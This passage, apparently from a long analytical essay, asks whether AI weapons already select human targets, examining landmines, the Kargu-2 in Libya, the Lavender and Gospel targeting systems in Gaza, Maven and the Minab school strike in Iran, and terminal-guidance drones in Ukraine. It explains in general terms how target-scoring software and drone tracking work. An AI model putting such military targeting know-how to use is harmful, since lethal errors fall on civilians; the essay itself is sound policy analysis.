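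Analysts disagreed about how much to infer from the passage. Zachary Kallenborn, one of the first to write about it, told Vincent that it "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that no outsider knew whether it had been. He added that the fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to tell what killed anyone. McDonald's position is stronger, because an implication in a report about arms shipments cannot show what a particular drone was doing. Kallenborn himself wrote, in the same article reprinted by Rešlová, that proof would be hard to get because a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether or not someone is flying it.

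The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) seems to have reached a similar judgement. In May 2021, nine weeks after the date on the Panel's report, it wrote that it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use apart from landmines. In a 2026 legal paper, the ICRC cites the Panel's paragraph only as evidence that armies are developing "offensive" weapons of this kind, and says that armies currently use autonomous weapons against objects rather than people. In August 2026 Guterres described the line as not yet crossed, so he evidently did not treat the paragraph by the UN's own experts as confirmation that it had been.

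### Three weapons and four questions

| | Anti-personnel mine | Patriot, March 2003 | Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the machine pick the specific target? | Yes, whoever sets off the sensor | It classified the target, and the crew chose to fire | Possibly; Turkish sources deny it |
| Was the target a person? | Yes | No, a supposed missile that was really a crewed jet | Unknown; the Panel mentions convoys and troops |
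| Could a human still stop it? | Rarely, once the soldiers who laid it have gone | Yes, for about a minute before launch | Unknown |
| How good is the evidence? | Very good, from decades of recorded injuries | Good, from a published official inquiry | Poor, a few sentences with no identified witness |

Only the mine is clearly both autonomous and aimed at people. The argument that the line was crossed before AI therefore depends on mines, and the evidence from Libya adds little to it.

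### Why the Red Cross counts mines, and what that does to the warning

The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* calls mines "rudimentary autonomous weapons". They are rudimentary because they stay where they are laid and react to one crude signal. They count as autonomous weapons because the person who lays a mine does not know who will set it off, or when. In the ICRC's view, autonomous weapons are dangerous because their users lack this knowledge, whether the sensor is a spring or a camera. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a statement to governments in Geneva, uses an older name that shows the resemblance, "victim-activated weapons".

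Some governments say there is too little evidence of harm to justify new rules. The ICRC replies that the harm from weapons that fire without a human choosing the target is well documented, because mines have been causing it for decades.

The ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons draws on the 1997 mine treaty, in which most states prohibited mines designed to be set off by a person. Neither ban covers weapons aimed at vehicles. States had first agreed in 1980 to restrict landmines, and in 1996 they tightened the rules with requirements such as fences, monitoring and limits on how long a mine stayed active. The next year, most of them decided that restrictions were not enough for anti-personnel mines.

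The ICRC's definition expressly includes weight among the signals that can trigger an autonomous weapon. A mine's pressure plate, set to give way under a human foot, is therefore a target profile for people, though a bad one, because a sheep of the right weight would also set it off. A camera that recognises human outlines would be better, but it too would make mistakes. Someone might object that a mine just lies in the ground, whereas "targeting" means that a machine recognises something as a human and goes after it. That is a natural way to use the word, but it is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's definition.

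So the appeal of August 2026 is late if taken literally. The ICRC avoided this problem in 2021 by adding "except anti-personnel landmines" to its statement that no such weapons were in use. Guterres and Spoljaric made no exception. They most likely left mines unmentioned because a treaty already covers them. If so, the appeal is narrower than it sounds and concerns new weapons that pick out people, above all ones that can move.

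People can fence off a minefield, map it and eventually clear it, and anyone who stays out of it is safe from it. Avoiding one area does not protect people from a drone that can move in search of them. But a mine can kill a child decades after the war, while a drone's battery may last less than an hour. The objection that no human decided on a particular death applies to both weapons.

Whether the new weapons are already in use matters to the ICRC because of what happened with mines. The ICRC argues that bans work best before armies have the weapon, citing blinding lasers, which states prohibited in 1995 before anyone had fielded them. The mine ban came after armies had laid mines in many countries, and some military powers still refuse to give them up. If Kargu-2s did hunt soldiers in Libya in 2020, which the Panel's few sentences don't establish, the chance for an early ban had passed before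 most diplomats had heard of the drone.

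## Software that proposes targets in Gaza and Iran

Software proposed many of the targets for air strikes in Gaza and Iran, but people approved the strikes. One Israeli officer who used such a program described approving a name in about 20 seconds. The dispute in these cases is over how much thought an approval needs before it counts as a human choice, whereas in Libya nobody outside the fighting could tell whether a person had approved an attack.

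These programs are decision-support systems, which fall outside the Red Cross and Pentagon definitions of an autonomous weapon, although some people who say AI is already killing people are referring to them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes armies rapidly adopting AI to help decide whom to attack, by what means, and with how much harm to civilians.

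### From surveillance data to a strike

An army starts by collecting data, such as the satellite images, social media feeds and intercepted communications mentioned in an interview broadcast by PBS. To produce a list of people, the army gives the software examples in the form of records of people the army already believes are militants. The software learns which features these people share and scores everyone else by how closely they match. Somebody then sets a cut-off, and everyone who scores above it goes on the list.

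Before an aircraft can strike a named person, other software tracks them, often through a phone, and estimates how many civilians are nearby. Staff then choose a weapon, an officer authorises the strike, and a crew carries it out. The process for a list of buildings is similar, except that the software matches images and records to a place.

The software company Palantir makes the main American system, the Maven Smart System. ABC 17 News describes a demonstration in which the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, showed the system identifying a possible target and moving it into a "workflow" for commanders to consider. Staff had previously needed eight or nine separate systems to do this.

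People pick the examples, set the cut-off and decide how many civilian deaths to accept, but these are general policies. The only decision they make about a particular person or building is the final authorisation, so the argument about whether machines select targets depends on what happens at that step.

### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024 +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call, published *‘Lavender’*, in which the journalist Yuval Abraham reported the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war in Gaza. The officers said a program called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples of suspicious features, such as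 sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

According to four of the officers, Lavender marked some 37,000 people, most of them junior. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said this was the peak figure and that it depended on the rating cut-off. Commanders kept demanding more targets, and on days when there were too few, the officers attacked people with lower ratings. B. said that with a broader definition of a Hamas operative, Lavender began marking police officers and civil defence workers.

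About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had correctly predicted 90% of the affiliations with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the program had marked someone. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man. The people wrongly marked included relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

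The army usually attacked these men at home, because they were easiest to find there. A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a man entered his family's house, but sometimes he wasn't there when the bomb destroyed it. Two of the officers said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative during the first weeks of the war.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings as targets. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. A former officer said that a person reviewed each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had already told an interviewer that the army's AI "machine" generated 100 new targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, and that the army had sometimes created 50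 in a year before that.

Lavender is a better test of the red line than the Gospel because it produces a list of people. But the Gospel recommends some homes as targets because a suspected militant lives there. The target is then formally a building even when the aim is to kill a resident, which makes the Gospel harder to classify than a missile that homes in on radar.

### The army's reply and what is known now

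The Israeli military denied to Abraham that it had a kill list. In its fuller reply, quoted in the encyclopedia article *AI assisted targeting in the Gaza Strip*, it called information systems "merely tools for analysts" and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definitions. According to Nover's *Israel’s lethal AI*, the army also told CNN that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, but it did not deny that Lavender existed.

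Some of this is hard to reconcile with what Israeli officers had said in public. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said the army had used it in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads, but insisted that people "of flesh and blood" made the decisions. In November 2023 the army announced that it was using the Gospel to produce targets quickly. So it is well established that Israel had software for rating people and for proposing buildings as targets.

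How officers used Lavender after October 2023 is less certain. Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were unnamed and that it had not verified their claims. +972 shared the same accounts with The Guardian, so the two publications' reports are not independent evidence. In a later podcast, +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said he wanted at least three sources, and often four or five, for a claim that rested on testimony alone. The 37,000 figure meets that standard. The 20-second figure, probably the most quoted detail in the investigation, came from one officer describing his own habit.

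In the same podcast, Abraham said The New York Times had since confirmed the allowance of up to 20 civilian deaths. That supports the officers' general reliability, but it doesn't confirm how long anyone spent on each name. According to Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*, a 2024 assessment of the army's digital tools, the organisation sent the army detailed questions in May and received no answer.

There is still good reason to take the officers seriously. Some of them approved of the system, so they had little motive to make its use sound more careless than it was. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another officer thought checking junior militants was a waste of time.

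The accounts conflict on whether every man was reviewed individually. B. said of the thousands of people killed, "We didn't go through them one by one". If he meant this literally, some men did not get even a 20-second review.

### What the numbers imply

A list of 37,000 names with an error rate of 10% would contain about 3,700 people who should not be on it. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, and ten officers could do it in under three working days. If they spent an hour on each name, the ten officers would need about 460 working days.

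A reviewer can tell in twenty seconds that a target is a woman and so doesn't belong on a list of male militants. If one in ten of the 3,700 wrong names is a woman's, this check removes 370 names and leaves 3,330 men who were marked by mistake. The error rate falls only from 10% to about 9%.

The 10% error rate is uncertain. If the army checked 400 names and found 40 wrong, sampling error alone means the true rate could be from about 7% to 13%, or between 2,600 and 4,800 people. More importantly, the sample came from one version of the list. Lowering the cut-off adds people who look less like known militants, so the error rate on a longer list was probably higher.

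Another figure suggests the same. If 90% of the 37,000 names were correct, Lavender had found 33,300 militants. +972 reported that Israel estimated Hamas's membership at about 30,000. Islamic Jihad's fighters might make up the difference, and the estimate could have been too low. But the program would still have had to find nearly every militant in Gaza. That seems unlikely, since according to B., Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

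The army did not necessarily strike everyone on the list, and some men survived, so none of this means that Israel killed 3,700 people because of a software error. But a strike on the wrong man's home could also kill his family.

### Maven in Iran and the school in Minab

The United States used Maven on a large scale when it and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior American officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven, which had Anthropic's language model Claude built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

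In the first hours of the war, a missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, figures Egypt Independent repeats. President Trump blamed Iran. The next day, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of an American-made Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, ProPublica reported. A preliminary Pentagon assessment then pointed to the United States, according to WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). By September the US military had still not formally accepted responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

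The best-documented cause of the strike is an outdated record. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, the United States had classed the building as an Iranian naval facility before it became a school. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. One person familiar with the strike told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. The accounts differ on how the building was listed, but they agree that the intelligence was wrong.

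AI's role in the strike is disputed. In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign said humans were at fault, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Six months later, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review had listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with old satellite imagery and staffing cuts, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision.

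These accounts can all be true. If Maven drew on the database, it could have recommended the school because people had failed to correct the entry, and a commander could have approved it because nobody checked again. US procedure includes an optional step, called target vetting, to test the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder found it unclear whether anyone had taken that step for Minab. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

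Officials have confirmed that Maven proposed and prioritised targets in the campaign. Unnamed officials have alleged that it proposed this school, but no published evidence shows that it launched or authorised the strike. The time spent reviewing each proposal is also unknown. If a single team had checked 1,000 proposals one after another on the first day, it would have had 86 seconds for each, but 20 teams would have had almost half an hour. Without knowing the number of reviewers, we can't conclude from the thousand targets alone that the review was careless.

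US Central Command responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence. Under the old process, people had reviewed the building several times and also missed the school. Software that compared target entries with public maps might have caught it. Whether Maven has made strikes safer overall is a separate question. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined its early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm.

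### Whether a quick approval is a choice

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a human rights body of the US House of Representatives, considered these cases at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). It heard from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three other witnesses, and put Abraham's Lavender article on the record. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval might not amount to control as AI shortened the time available to intervene.

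One concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite reason to doubt it. People who see the machine's answer first tend to look for reasons it could be right. Checking feels like wasted effort if the machine is usually right, and an officer who rejects a name must justify the delay to a superior who wants more targets. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had similarly trained to trust their system. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that standard tests of AI models reveal little about how people use them under stress and within a military hierarchy.

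Deferring to software leads to more mistakes when people would have done better by themselves. Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy at recognising objects at roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts. At those rates, an analyst who accepted all the software's answers would make about 400 mistakes per 1,000 objects, compared with 160 for analysts working alone. The data date from 2024 or earlier and current versions may do better, but a human check can't correct any mistakes if the analyst never disagrees with the software.

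Critics of Lavender can go further and say that the machine chose the victims. If it had given a man's high rating to his neighbour instead, the officer would have confirmed that the neighbour was male and approved his death after the same 20 seconds. The software's rating, not the officer's review, explains why one man was bombed and the other was not.

Military officials reply that a person who can reject a proposed target is still the one deciding. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, distinguished in comments to Task & Purpose between AI that supports the decisions leading to a strike and AI that controls them. Commanders also approved lists in a hurry long before AI. A general might spend only seconds on each of fifty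 names prepared by his staff, and people would still regard him as the one who chose the targets.

But in the general's case, somebody on the staff had looked into each man. Likewise, before the war, the Israeli army could mark a person for assassination only after an officer had cross-checked the evidence that he was a senior militant. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, its list included men whom no person had ever judged to be militants. The officer's power to refuse makes him responsible for the strike, as someone who signs a contract unread is bound by it, but it does not show that he selected the target.

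The other reply is that these systems are not weapons, since Lavender produces a list and a crew must still drop the bomb. This is correct under the current definitions, and American lawmakers seem to read them the same way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee wants to extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, which would be unnecessary if the directive already covered it. Still, Guterres and Spoljaric use the term "autonomous targeting" in their appeal, and choosing whom to attack is a large part of targeting.

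The critics have a harder time showing that Lavender was autonomous. An automatic gun can kill while its guard is asleep, but nobody on Lavender's list would have been attacked if the officers reviewing it had done nothing. A process that stops unless a person acts is not autonomous in the ordinary sense, however little thought the person gives to it. Lavender probably did select people, but it did not attack them "without further human interventions", as the Red Cross definition requires. B.'s remark about not going through people one by one weakens this argument, though even then officers and air crews had to act before anyone died.

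| | Lavender, Gaza, from 2023 | Maven, Minab, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the machine pick the specific target? | In effect yes, if the officers' accounts are right | Alleged; Bloomberg reports that Maven recommended the site |
| Was the target a person? | Yes | No, a building wrongly recorded as a military site |
| Could a human still stop it? | Yes, by refusing to authorise the strike | Yes, before launch, under US procedure |
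| How good is the evidence? | Fair: six unnamed insiders, partly supported by public statements | Good on the outdated record, poor on the role of AI |

Better evidence could exist, because a decision-support system can record what it proposed and what the officer did next. The most useful figure would be how often officers rejected a proposal. With a 10% error rate, careful reviewers would have rejected roughly 3,700 of Lavender's 37,000 names, while reviewers who checked only whether the target was a woman would have rejected far fewer. Neither army has published such a figure. The Pentagon may not have the records. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* reports that the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played any part in strikes that reportedly killed civilians in Iraq in 2024.

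## Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack without a pilot

In Gaza and Iran, software proposed targets and people carried out the strikes. With many drones in Ukraine, a pilot chooses the target and software flies the drone into it. Engineers call this terminal guidance, because the software steers only during the last part of the attack. Both the Russian and Ukrainian armies use it, mainly because jammers keep cutting the radio link between drone and pilot.

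The fullest first-hand account is The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), for which the reporter C. J. Chivers visited manufacturers, test ranges and front-line units over 18 months. It describes a strike near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Lipa wanted to hit a warehouse where a Russian drone team seemed to have moved in. Jamming had already stopped two attempts by another pilot. Lipa was flying a Bumblebee, a four-rotor drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. His navigator compared the camera picture with a map, they agreed on the building, and Lipa flipped a switch. The drone lost its signal on the way down but still hit the wall.

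### Why jamming favours autonomy

A pilot steers a small attack drone and receives its camera picture by radio. A jammer disrupts both signals by filling their frequencies with noise. Armies put jammers beside the most valuable targets, such as command bunkers, artillery and tanks, so the picture often breaks up during the final approach, when the pilot most needs it. Hills and the curve of the Earth also disrupt the signals when a drone descends far from its pilot.

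One way to avoid jamming is to run a fibre-optic cable from the pilot to the drone, but the drone has to carry and unwind it. Another is terminal guidance, which needs no connection to the pilot once the attack begins.

Clayton Swope argued in a 2024 article, reprinted in the Connecticut Debate Association's *This House opposes delegating lethal military decisions to artificial intelligence* (2026), that jamming will sometimes succeed and that armies therefore need machines able to decide whom to kill. That goes much further than what Lipa's drone did, because a pilot whose link fails in the last ten seconds has already chosen the target. Jamming is only a reason to let software choose a target if the link fails before the pilot has seen one, for instance because the enemy is jamming a whole district.

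### From the pilot's mark to the impact

The pilot flies the drone using its video feed. When a target comes into view, the pilot places a cursor over it and confirms. The software then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and keeps steering the drone towards it. It can do this even if the link to the pilot drops, because the camera and the computer are both on board.

Chivers watched a Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics, test Underdog, a module that attaches to other makers' drones. The test pilot marked a moving car and took his hands off the controls. The driver tried for half an hour to shake off the drone and failed. Each time, the pilot took back control just before impact. So a pilot with a working link can call off the attack, but Lipa could not have done so once he lost his signal.

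Early versions of Underdog could handle the last 400 metres of an attack, and by summer 2025 the distance was 2,000 metres. At 70 miles an hour, about the top speed of these small drones, 400 metres takes 13 seconds and 2,000 metres takes just over a minute. Not much changes around a parked tank in 13 seconds, but in a minute a civilian car could pull up beside it or the crew could climb out with their hands raised. The longer range lets a pilot lock on to a target before the drone reaches the jammers, but it also lengthens the time in which nobody may be able to stop the drone.

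### Following, finding again and searching

People use the phrase "AI drone" for three quite different abilities.

The simplest is following an object that a person has marked, as Underdog does.

Finding an object again after losing it is harder. If the marked truck drives behind a barn and the software loses it, the software has to search for the truck and recognise it when it reappears. The same ability would let a drone hunt for a target that a person photographed earlier. Andriy Kovalenko, an official at Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, described guidance modules under development that compare a previously detected target with what the drone sees in the field, according to Apostrophe. A person still chose the truck, but if two similar trucks are parked behind the barn, the software determines which one the drone hits.

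Searching means that nobody has marked anything. The drone has an area and a target profile, and it attacks whatever fits.

When a drone searches for a target, the machine is selecting it under both the Red Cross and the Pentagon definitions. Following a target that a person chose doesn't count as machine selection. Finding that target again usually doesn't either, because the person selected the specific target and a wrong match is a mistake in carrying out that choice. But finding a target again becomes searching as the description of it gets looser. For example, "a truck near the barn" could mean any truck there, unlike "the truck in this photograph".

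Some long-range drones are close to this boundary. X-Drone, another Ukrainian company, trains software to recognise targets such as fuel tanks and parked aircraft at the end of a long flight. If a planner has picked one particular fuel tank, the software's task is to find it, but if any of the twenty tanks at a depot will do, the planner has chosen only the depot and the software chooses the tank. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with 117 drones it had smuggled into Russia. Ukrainian agents said AI took over when the drones lost contact with their pilots, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It probably makes little moral difference which bomber a drone hits at an airfield full of them, but the software's choice would matter a great deal if the instruction were "any soldier in this village".

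### How common each ability is

Drones now routinely follow targets without a pilot, though this was still far from normal in 2025. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* reported that Ukraine had dozens of such systems in late 2024, but only a small proportion of its drones used them. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reported that in June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, judged that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale.

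By the end of 2025, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules, and X-Drone's founder said his company had provided more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons. In April 2025, President Putin said Russia had built 1.5 million drones in a year. If Ukraine used the same number, the two companies' 80,000 units would be about 5% of the total. Chivers found that drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most of the wounds.

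In August 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reported that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems were in use and that more than 200 companies were making AI drones. The ministry wants every front-line drone to have such software, but it didn't say what share has it now. Чиренко (2026), in *Цього року Міноборони купить на 300% більше дронів*, reported that the ministry had contracted 300% more drones for 2026 than for the year before, so even if the share with AI stayed the same, there would be four times as many of them. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, quotes the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that drones now account for 95% of battlefield strikes.

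A pilot still flies most of these drones for most of the flight. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported in June that Ukrainians still flew their drones by hand until the final approach. In October, NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) described a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which dozens of Ukrainian units use. Its maker, The Fourth Law, designed the drone's software to take over from the pilot for the last 500 metres.

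The appeal is a higher hit rate. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, said AI had raised the accuracy of first-person-view drones, which pilots fly using live video from the drone, from 30–50% to around 80%. At 80% accuracy, a unit needs an average of 1.25 drones per hit, compared with 2.5 at 40%. A flight to the target often takes 20 minutes and a pilot flies one drone at a time, so the improvement saves about 25 minutes per hit.

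The Bumblebee's manufacturer claims a direct-hit rate of over 70% in its pamphlet. That is in the same range, but the manufacturer is trying to sell the drone. Military technicians told Chivers that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be less accurate than those under skilled human control. Both accounts may be right, because the software helps most where jamming is heavy or the pilot is a beginner. A pilot in the Khartia Brigade, Lipa's unit, said the early Bumblebee needed a professional but that a "newbie" could now fly it.

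Prices are harder to establish. DeepLearning.AI's article mentions $500 drones that can destroy a $5 million rocket launcher. More advanced abilities require a better computer and camera, which add to the cost of a drone that is destroyed on its first successful flight. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which draws on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts, describes this added cost as a serious obstacle to using AI on a large scale.

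Russian use is less well documented. Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that investigates weapons, has found AI features in downed Russian drones, according to Chivers. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that Russian operators still had to set the target before the drone could pursue it. The Russian military channel Zvezda (2026) reported in September that an adviser to President Zelensky had admitted Russia was ahead in AI for drones, and that Russian specialists were already using autonomous target search. Zvezda has an obvious interest in this claim. But LB.ua (2026) reported that the wreckage of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July also indicated that it had chosen its own target.

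Russia is expanding too. Its deputy defence minister said drone deliveries had more than doubled since 2025, according to Sputnik's *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026). That figure covers all drones, with or without AI. In October the defence ministry gave developers access to its combat drone data, which will help them train recognition software, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*.

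| Ability | What a person chooses | Machine selection? | Known use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | This object, on live video | No | Daily on the Ukrainian side, in tens of thousands of drones; also Russian |
| Finding again | This object, seen earlier | Usually not | Some long-range drones; no published count |
| Searching | An area and a kind of target | Yes | A few reported cases, including Ukraine's 2024 trial without an operator |

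The last row is the least certain. The headline of Euromaidan Press's article says killer robots don't exist, but one of its sources, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard with the call sign Walrus, said both sides already had the capability and did not use it widely. He expected more of it within 18 months. The headline is consistent with his remark only if "exist" means something like "work reliably in large numbers".

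### Ukraine's rule and what the pilot sees

Under Ukraine's stated policy, a human operator makes the final decision on which target to select and attack. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an article from the state-run outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that the defence ministry's rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages. It also says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Perhaps the ministry has a rule for current equipment but no broader doctrine.

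Read literally, the rule requires a check in the final stages, which a pilot cannot make once the drone has lost its link. Terminal guidance is designed to work without a link, so the rule makes sense only if the pilot's check before release counts.

Despite the rule, the Ukrainian government was trying to stimulate "every stage of autonomy", according to Fedorov, then first deputy prime minister, in an interview with Chivers. Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, according to NPR.

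The makers mostly describe the same arrangement as the ministry. At The Fourth Law's test, the head of the team said that humans select the target. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that this kind of software could be used to "choose a target autonomously", but he was listing what image recognition makes possible, so this doesn't show that the Lupynis does it. Bumblebees also needed a human to designate targets in 2025, according to Chivers. According to LB.ua, the Khartia Brigade said in March 2026 that the Bumblebee could pick out a specific target, lock on and work with or without a pilot. It is unclear whether "without a pilot" refers only to the last stretch or to more of the attack.

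The pilot's role also depends on whether the pilot or the software detects the target first. The Bumblebee's software draws green squares around possible targets, including foot soldiers, often before the pilot spots them. A soldier quoted in Radio Liberty's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026) was delighted that the AI could detect and mark a target from a kilometre away when the pilot might not see it at all.

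If the pilot then confirms a square around something too small to make out, he is trusting the software much as the Israeli officers trusted Lavender's list. He has an advantage over them because he can fly the drone closer and look, but this brings it nearer to the jammers. Locking on is therefore safest from jamming when the target is smallest on the screen. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* reports that a pilot in the Kharkiv region recalled hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, and thought he could not have done it without AI.

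Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is a "nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. His objection applies better to approving green squares at long range, but it is too sweeping for a strike like the one at Borysivka, where two people found the building themselves and checked it against a map.

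### Whether searching is only a software setting

A drone that can mark soldiers on a screen, follow a marked object and dive on it can already do most of what an autonomous attack requires. The pilot still has to confirm the target after the drone marks it and before the drone pursues it. On this view, an army could remove that step whenever it wished by changing a setting, which would turn a lawful semi-autonomous drone into a weapon that crosses the red line.

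The step from finding a chosen target again to searching for a new one looks particularly small. Software looking for one photographed truck already compares everything in view with a description, and with a less specific description it would match any truck.

Chivers reports something similar at X-Drone in the full text of his article, which the web page *Ukranian Drones* reproduces. The founder said the company's quadcopters could attack Russian soldiers with or without a human in the loop. Pilots can abort an attack on a target the software has selected, but if communications fail, the drones could hunt for targets on their own. Chivers wrote that it was not clear whether this was happening. The pilot needs the radio to abort an attack, so Russian jamming could remove the human from the loop without anyone changing a setting in the field.

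Developers' main objection is that recognising a target is much harder than following it. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. A National Guard programmer with the call sign Jack said detection becomes unreliable when the target is only a few pixels across. Snow can confuse software trained on summer footage. After the attack on its bombers, Russia painted its aircraft differently and laid tyres on them to make them harder to recognise.

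The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says its own system detects 70% of the enemy equipment in its video streams, taking 2.2 seconds for each item. The ministry did not say how often the system marks something that isn't a target. For a drone acting alone, that error matters more than missing a tank, which is fairly harmless.

Even a low rate of false alarms can put many civilians at risk. Suppose there are 20 enemy soldiers and 180 civilians in and around a front-line village. Software that recognises 90% of the soldiers and mistakes 5% of the civilians for soldiers would mark 18 soldiers and 9 civilians, so one in three of the people it marked would be a civilian. A pilot looking at each marked person might catch many of these mistakes, but nobody checks the people a searching drone marks.

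A drone that attacks people without a pilot would also have to recognise a surrender. In June 2025 Russian troops surrendered to a Ukrainian ground robot carrying explosives, and drones overhead filmed them holding up cardboard signs, according to DeepLearning.AI's article. A person watching the video could read the signs, but software trained to find infantry might have identified the men as infantry and missed the surrender. Such software might also have trouble telling the two armies apart, and soldiers on both sides worry about friendly fire.

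These objections show that a drone searching for people would make many mistakes, not that an army couldn't use one. A commander who believes that only enemy soldiers remain in an area may decide that a false alarm would only waste a drone. Armies have laid millions of mines that could not recognise anything. So the technical problems probably explain why such drones are still rare, but they are weak evidence that nobody has used them. The problems are also getting smaller. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, expects the next version of its software to match the best human pilots at identifying targets. However, his company sells the software, and the targets he showed Euromaidan Press were vehicles.

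### The four questions for an ordinary strike

In a strike like the one at Borysivka, the pilot, not the software, picks the specific target. That alone keeps ordinary terminal guidance from crossing the red line, even if the target is a person and nobody can call the drone back.

Most of the documented targets are objects. NORDA's list of early hits consists of artillery, trucks, mobile radars and a tank. But a pilot can mark a person as easily as a truck, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine trains its recognition software on images of infantry as well as vehicles. Lipa's target was a building, though he hoped to kill or drive off the people inside. In another attack, Bumblebees and a piloted drone destroyed a howitzer in a bunker, all striking targets that people had designated. The last Bumblebee also scattered ten small anti-personnel mines around it, which would go off without a person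 selecting the victim.

A human can stop the attack while the radio link works. Once the link is lost, the drone acts like a fire-and-forget missile, and the attack ends within a minute or so.

There is good evidence of how these drones work, because reporters from two news organisations watched tests and interviewed the pilots and engineers. Evidence about any single strike is usually much weaker. At Borysivka, for example, a second drone filmed the explosion, but only Lipa's team could have known that he was no longer steering.

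## Ukraine's 2024 test of drones with no operator

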